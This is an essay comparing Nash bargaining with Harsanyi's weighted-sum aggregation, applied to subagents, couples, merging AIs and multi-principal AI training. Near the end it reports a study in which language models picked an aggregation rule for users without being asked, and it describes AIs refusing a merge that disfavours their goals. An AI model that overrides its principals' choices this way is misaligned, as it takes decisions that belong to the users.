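Garrabrant gives no general rule for where to draw the boundary and thinks it depends on context. He sometimes approves of his own subagents exploiting one another and sometimes doesn't, and the same goes for his family and his country.

For example, suppose two-thirds of a person wants to save the world and one-third wants to play video games. The person is equally likely to be in any of five worlds, numbered 1 to 5, and an hour of effort in world n is n times as likely to save the world as an hour in world 1. Let p₁ to p₅ be the shares of time the person spends on saving the world in each. The world-saving part cares about all five worlds, so its utility is p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅. If the play-loving part also cares about its total play time across worlds, its utility is 5 − (p₁ + p₂ +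 p₃ + p₄ + p₅).

The Nash solution is then to save the world full time in worlds 3, 4 and 5 and to play full time in worlds 1 and 2. Both parts do better than if they split the time two to one in every world. But Garrabrant objects that this misdescribes the desire to play, because someone who wants to play games tonight doesn't feel compensated by a different version of themselves playing in another world. He therefore divides the play-loving part into five, one for each world, each with weight 1/15 and utility 1 − pᵢ, the time left for play in its world.

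| Method | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | World 5 | World-saving utility | Total play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bargain in each world | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 10 | 1.67 |
| One play-loving part | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Five play-loving parts | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 10 | 2.28 |

The last row follows because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers. With these weights, the quantity to maximize is the geometric mean of 15 numbers, with the world-saving utility counted ten times and the playing time in each world counted once. Multiplying the playing time in world i by 10i changes only the units, and the 15 numbers then always add up to 150, so their geometric mean is at most 10. It reaches 10 only when every number is 10, which requires the playing time in world i to be 1/i.

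Dividing the person into five parts matters only because the parts want different things. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that splitting a party into identical copies that share its weight changes nothing, since x^a × x^b = x^(a+b). The result also depends a good deal on the differences between Garrabrant's worlds being mild. If effort in world 5 were a hundred times as effective as in world 1, instead of five times, the person's life would be much less balanced, with about 91% of the time in world 5 spent saving the world and all of the time in the other four spent playing.

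### One large bargain or many small ones

The first row of the table comes from bargaining in each world separately. The other two come from letting the parts trade across worlds, which requires the person to keep to the agreement after learning which world is real. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the same issue arises for someone who has two decisions to make.

In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give a million dollars either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to helping homeless people. She is equally confident in a utilitarian theory, on which the donation matters most, and a common-sense theory, on which not killing matters most.

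| Combination | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny takes the decisions one at a time, the theories disagree about each, so under Nash bargaining she tosses a fair coin for each decision, and the expected utility is 0 according to both theories. If she takes them together, she follows each theory on the issue that matters more according to that theory. She lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk, which has a utility of 9 according to both.

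Bargaining over everything at once would solve this, but no one can list all the decisions they will ever face. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that a usable theory must therefore give roughly consistent answers when applied to smaller problems, and that Nash bargaining doesn't. One could treat the joint bargain as the correct answer and the separate ones as approximations, but in Jenny's case the approximation loses everything the theories could have gained from each other. A practical compromise is to bargain jointly over groups of decisions in which the parties care most about different things, since those offer the largest gains from trade.

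### Groups within groups

Parties often bargain as groups, as when countries negotiate on behalf of their citizens. Suppose A, B and C divide a pie, and each values a share in proportion to its size. With equal weights and zero points at no pie, each gets a third. Now let A and B form a group whose score is the geometric mean of their utilities, √(ab). If the group has a weight of 2/3 and C has 1/3, the quantity to maximize is

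(√(ab))^(2/3) × c^(1/3) = (abc)^(1/3),

which is the same as in the three-way bargain. If the group and C have equal weights, C gets half the pie, and A and B get a quarter each. The result is independent of the grouping only if a group's weight is the sum of its members' weights.

Garrabrant's bettors can also be combined into one without changing the net bet. Suppose a third bettor has 200 dollars and, before the first flip, finds the other two equally credible. This bettor gives tails a probability of 65% and bets 60 dollars on it, which equals the net bet of the other two (80 dollars on tails minus 20 on heads). The bets match only if the bettors can take either side at fair odds. If everyone instead staked everything on the likelier side, the first two would cancel out, while the third would bet 200 dollars on tails. So under majority rule, a lot depends on who belongs to which bloc.

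It also requires the group to have a fallback of zero. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, posted in December 2025, argues that groups usually have something to fall back on, because their members can keep cooperating with each other if talks with outsiders fail. Suppose A and B would get nothing alone, but could secure a tenth of the pie each as a pair. Subtracting that fallback from the group's score gives

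(√(ab) − 0.1)^(2/3) × c^(1/3).

C's share now falls from a third to about 27%, and A and B get about 37% each. The three-way bargain, in which everyone's fallback is to be alone, still gives each of them a third.

Both results are mathematically correct, but they rest on different assumptions about what happens if the talks fail. C could also threaten to form a pair with A or B. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* avoids this problem for teams by assuming that all members act separately unless everyone agrees. It leaves open how to set the fallbacks when some members would stay together.

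## Choosing between Nash bargaining and Harsanyi's weighted sum

The main argument for adding utilities instead of multiplying them is Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. Garrabrant's opening post doesn't mention it, but commenters and later writers brought it up, and Garrabrant rejected one of its premises in a later post of the sequence.

### What Harsanyi proved

Suppose that each party's ranking of lotteries, and the group's, meets the conditions for having a utility function. Suppose also that the group respects unanimity, meaning that if everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group, and if someone also finds it strictly better, the group prefers it. Harsanyi proved that the group must then rank lotteries by a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities.

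Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the adding by comparing two gambles. Say that Ann and Ben would each like a piece of fruit. In the first coin toss, both get one on heads and neither does on tails. In the second, only Ann gets one on heads and only Ben on tails. Each person has a 50% chance either way, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and the group has to be indifferent too. If the group maximizes the expectation of a utility function G, then

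½ G(both) + ½ G(neither) = ½ G(Ann only) + ½ G(Ben only).

With G(neither) set to 0, the value of both getting fruit is the value of only Ann getting it plus the value of only Ben getting it. Unanimity also requires the group to follow each person's preferences whenever the other is unaffected, so each person's part of the sum is their own utility times a constant.

Nash bargaining respects unanimity and treats the two tosses as equally good. But a group that uses it does not maximize expected utility, because it would rather toss a coin for an indivisible object than give it to either person.

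The theorem establishes that such a group trades Ann's utility against Ben's at one fixed rate in every decision, whereas under Nash bargaining the rate depends on the available options. The theorem does not supply the missing scaling factors. Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, repeat Amartya Sen's point that the weights depend on which units represent each person's utility.

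Sen also doubted that the theorem supports utilitarianism about welfare. If people's well-being were the cube of the utility that represents their choices among lotteries, the group would be adding cube roots of well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that such a rule gives priority to people who are badly off. This objection matters less when the aim is to combine preferences.

### Dividing 100 dollars

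Suppose Ann and Ben have to divide 100 dollars, and each values every dollar equally. If Ann gets x dollars, the weighted sum is Ax + B(100 − x), where A and B combine weights and scaling factors. Maximizing it gives all the money to Ann if A is larger than B, and to Ben if B is larger. If they are equal, every split has the same sum. Nash bargaining splits the money in proportion to the weights, so weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give Ann 60 dollars and Ben 40. A small change in the weights moves a few dollars under Nash bargaining but can move all 100 under the weighted sum.

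Some advocates of geometric averaging therefore read Harsanyi's theorem as an impossibility result. They argue that a group that maximizes expected utility cannot represent an agreement between people who would each refuse to get nothing. This is a little too strong, because when A and B are equal, the group may still settle on 60 and 40, though it has no reason to prefer that split to any other. The contrast also weakens if each additional dollar is worth less than the last. For example, if utility is the square root of money, maximizing an equally weighted sum splits the money equally.

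But expected utility is linear in probabilities, so the contrast returns when the good can't be divided. Suppose there is one hat, and the group finds it equally good for Ann or Ben to have it. The independence axiom implies that replacing half of Ann's chance with an equal chance for Ben makes no difference, so a coin toss is no better than giving Ann the hat. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives Ben a fair chance. A defender of the axiom can reply that if the coin lands in Ann's favor, the group again has to choose between giving her the hat and tossing a coin, and the argument for tossing seems to apply again.

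### A couple that violates independence

Garrabrant's example is a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, and Bob has a stronger preference for Boston. There is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which they would accept. Garrabrant gives no utilities, so the table uses illustrative numbers, with equal weights for Alice and Bob.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
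|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Boston | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| California | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 1.1 | 8.2 | 9.02 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 1 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

If California is impossible, the couple chooses Boston. If they have an 80% chance of California, they choose Atlanta as their fallback. With that 80% chance fixed, the plans with Boston and Atlanta differ only in the fallback, so the independence axiom would require Boston in both cases.

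The choice reverses because the exchange rate between Alice's and Bob's utility changes. Moving from Boston to Atlanta raises Alice's utility by 0.5 and lowers Bob's by 3, so it is worthwhile only if one unit of her utility counts for more than six of his. One of her units counts for four of his when Boston is the Nash choice, and for about 7.5 in the plan with Atlanta as the fallback.

This seems to leave the couple open to exploitation. Suppose they adopt the Atlanta plan and the offer doesn't come. If they now start afresh, they prefer Boston and will pay a penny to switch to a plan they could have had for free at the start. Garrabrant replies that they wouldn't switch because they are updateless, meaning they keep to the policy they would have chosen before learning which situation they are in. Bob's preferences did very well in the possible worlds with California, and Alice gets Atlanta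 in return. Garrabrant extends this to couples who never made a plan, who can ask what they would have agreed on if they had thought about it in time.

The reply does block the exploitation, but Bob gives up a lot under it, since he gets neither California nor Boston. It also needs a starting date. With these numbers, Atlanta is the better fallback only if the chance of an offer is above about 56%. If the couple thought the chance was 40% in spring and 80% in summer, they would go to Boston under an agreement dated to spring and to Atlanta under one dated to summer.

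*Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, an article in the journal *Utilitas*, makes the related objection that giving extra priority to people with worse prospects can prescribe a sequence of choices that worsens everyone's prospects. Nash bargaining gives the same kind of priority because it averages the logarithms of expected utilities. For example, both members of the couple who pay the penny would have expected more if they had planned on Boston from the start. Updateless couples avoid this problem, unlike couples who bargain afresh at every step.

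### Ways of keeping the axiom

One commenter objected that a rule for group decisions isn't a preference. On this view, Nash bargaining is a mechanism, like a voting system, and calling it a form of rationality misleads people into thinking it refutes expected utility theory. Garrabrant asked whether Bob has preferences if the couple doesn't, since Bob can also be divided into competing motives. Much of this dispute is about words. The couple has to act either way, and someone can exploit a badly designed mechanism as easily as a badly behaved preference.

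Another commenter proposed describing the outcomes in more detail. "Atlanta after missing out on California" and "Atlanta when California was never possible" could then be different outcomes with different values for the couple, and the axiom would hold. But if Alice and Bob each care only about the city, both are indifferent between the two versions of Atlanta, and likewise between the two versions of Boston. A group that respects unanimity would have to be indifferent too, so giving the versions different values satisfies the axiom but violates unanimity, another of Harsanyi's premises. The proposal works only if Alice or Bob personally cares about the lost chance.

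Side payments are a better answer where they are possible. Suppose the couple makes Boston the fallback, and Bob promises to compensate Alice if they end up there. If he can give her something worth more than 0.5 to her while giving up less than 3 himself, both prefer this to the Atlanta plan. Garrabrant agrees that people who can transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximize the sum at that rate and then pay compensation. He used a big decision in the example because efficient compensation might not be possible for one.

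### Agents that merge or serve several principals

Wei Dai described a similar problem for AIs that consider merging. One AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. Another has the same utility function for staples. They can't both succeed, and a war could leave both with nothing. They might hand their resources to a new AI that maximizes the sum of their utilities. But the new AI would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, even if the difference was tiny. The AI with the less likely goal would foresee this and refuse to merge.

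A commenter suggested tossing a coin that both AIs trust and then building an AI that maximizes the winner's utility. This gives each side an equal chance, and the new AI satisfies the independence axiom. The odds can also be uneven, since an AI with a 30% chance of winning a war has reason to accept any lottery that gives it more than 30%.

Giving everything to the winner of a coin toss can rule out compromises that both people would prefer, though. For example, Ann and Ben both prefer the compromise C to a toss between their favorites, X and Y. They would do better to build an AI that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with weights that make C the best option. Such weights exist because the Nash choice also maximizes total utility when each person's utility is measured in suitable units. They would then need a coin only to break ties.

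The same construction works for the updateless couple. An agent that always counts one unit of Alice's utility as 7.5 of Bob's will take the job in California if the offer comes and choose Atlanta if it doesn't. So if the couple Nash bargain once over complete policies and then maximize a fixed weighted sum, they will behave as an updateless couple would. The only remaining disagreement with Harsanyi is about where the weights come from, and whether they should have been different if the couple had started with different prospects.

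This works when the parties agree on the probabilities. If they don't, Harsanyi's premises conflict under fairly mild conditions, according to Fleurbaey and colleagues. Critch worked out how an AI can serve principals with different beliefs. If its policy is Pareto optimal by the principals' own beliefs, the AI acts as if it started with a weight for each principal and maximized the weighted sum. After every observation, the weights shift toward whoever thought that observation more likely, as wealth shifted between the two bettors on the coin.

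In an example adapted from Critch, an AI divides a cake between its two principals, Alice and Bob, after seeing a red or green light. Each values the whole cake at 30 and half at 20. Alice is 90% sure the light will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. With fixed, equal weights, the AI always halves the cake, so each gets 20. But both would rather give Alice the whole cake on red and Bob the whole cake on green, because each expects 27 from that. Critch's method produces this policy. After a red light, it gives Alice a weight of 0.9 and Bob 0.1, so giving Alice the whole cake scores 27 and halving it scores 20. Bob then has to accept getting nothing because his prediction was wrong, much as Bob in the Atlanta example had to accept Atlanta.

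### Nash welfare in trained AI systems

Researchers have begun to use these rules as training objectives. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes work by Zhong and colleagues (2024), who learned a separate reward function for each party and then optimized a single policy for the Nash, utilitarian and egalitarian objectives. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) concludes that the behavior of such methods depends strongly on which objective developers choose.

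*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) shows how large the difference can be. Its learning agents played Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a river. The researchers chose one training method for its total harvest and another for its Nash welfare, then tested both on eight new random seeds. With five agents, the method chosen for total harvest produced 1,405 apples and a Nash welfare of 65. The method chosen for Nash welfare produced 1,353 apples, less than 4% fewer, and a Nash welfare of 270, which is about what each agent would get if the apples were divided equally.

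Other results from the same study are less encouraging. When the researchers used Nash welfare to choose the settings of the first method, the harvest rose to 1,710 apples, but one agent still got nothing. The measure includes an offset of 5, so an agent without apples doesn't reduce it to zero. In a second game, Commons Harvest, choosing settings by Nash welfare made some agents equal by lowering their production to that of ordinary learners without social preferences. The study therefore also reports what the worst-off agent gets.

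*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) evaluated models trained for 12 or 100 users with different tastes, measuring both Nash welfare and the satisfaction of the worst-off user. Its method, CurriPO, had the highest Nash welfare in all 16 settings and the highest satisfaction for the worst-off user in 15. Most of the alternatives left at least one user with almost no satisfaction, which can be missed when looking only at an average.

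The geometric mean can also be used directly as a training reward. In *GTAlign*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to maximize the geometric mean of the user's welfare and the model's own. They chose the geometric mean over a linear sum because it falls to zero if either side gets nothing. On the types of task used in training, this method raised answer quality by 4.9% and the combined welfare score by 7.2% compared with the baselines. But the model's "welfare" is a score for answer quality, brevity and correctly formatted reasoning, and answer quality also makes up half of the user's score, so this was a much easier test than one with two people whose interests are opposed.

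The choice of rule often makes little difference. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) compared the sum of payoffs, the minimum payoff and Nash welfare in two-player games and found that they largely agreed. The exception was Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to give way. In Chicken, mutual cooperation often has the same sum as an outcome where one player concedes, while the minimum and Nash welfare favor only mutual cooperation.

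When the rules disagree, language models tend to favor the sum. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that every model tested maximized total utility even when the prompt asked for a division "acceptable by all". *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) found a similar tendency in models that allocated resources, which often produced severe inequality.

The models in both studies are now old, but newer ones still choose a rule without being asked. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus two users' ratings of five options. In 1,200 of the 2,000 cases, the option with the highest total differed from the one that was best for the less satisfied user. When the prompt didn't say who should decide how to combine the ratings, the models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of these 1,200 cases.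 When the users reserved that decision for themselves, the models almost never recommended a single option, and nearly always explained the alternatives and asked the users to choose. Du didn't test Nash bargaining, but the result suggests that principals who disagree about the rule can usually keep an AI from choosing for them by telling it that the choice is theirs.

### What a principal can gain by lying

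When an AI learns preferences from several people, they may also report those preferences dishonestly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that existing training methods typically assume honest feedback, although people may gain by misreporting. Ben could exploit a weighted sum by exaggerating the scale of his utilities, but doing so would not change the outcome under Nash bargaining.

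He can still lie about his fallback. If he convinces the AI that he would get 0.5 without an agreement, his true expected utility rises from 0.6 to 0.75. Nash bargaining is especially sensitive to such claims because, as *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) notes, a single person at zero makes the whole product zero.

He can also lie about how much he likes the compromise. Suppose he claims that C is only as good as a 30% chance of Y, when for him it is really as good as a 60% chance. The Nash solution then changes from C to a lottery of about 71% C and 29% Y. This raises his true expected utility from 0.6 to 0.71 and lowers Ann's from 3 to 2.14.

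Ann has the same incentive. She might claim that C is only as good as a 60% chance of X, when the true figure is 75%. If Ben tells his lie too, C appears worse for both of them than some lottery between X and Y. The AI then tosses a fair coin between X and Y, which leaves both worse off than if they had told the truth.
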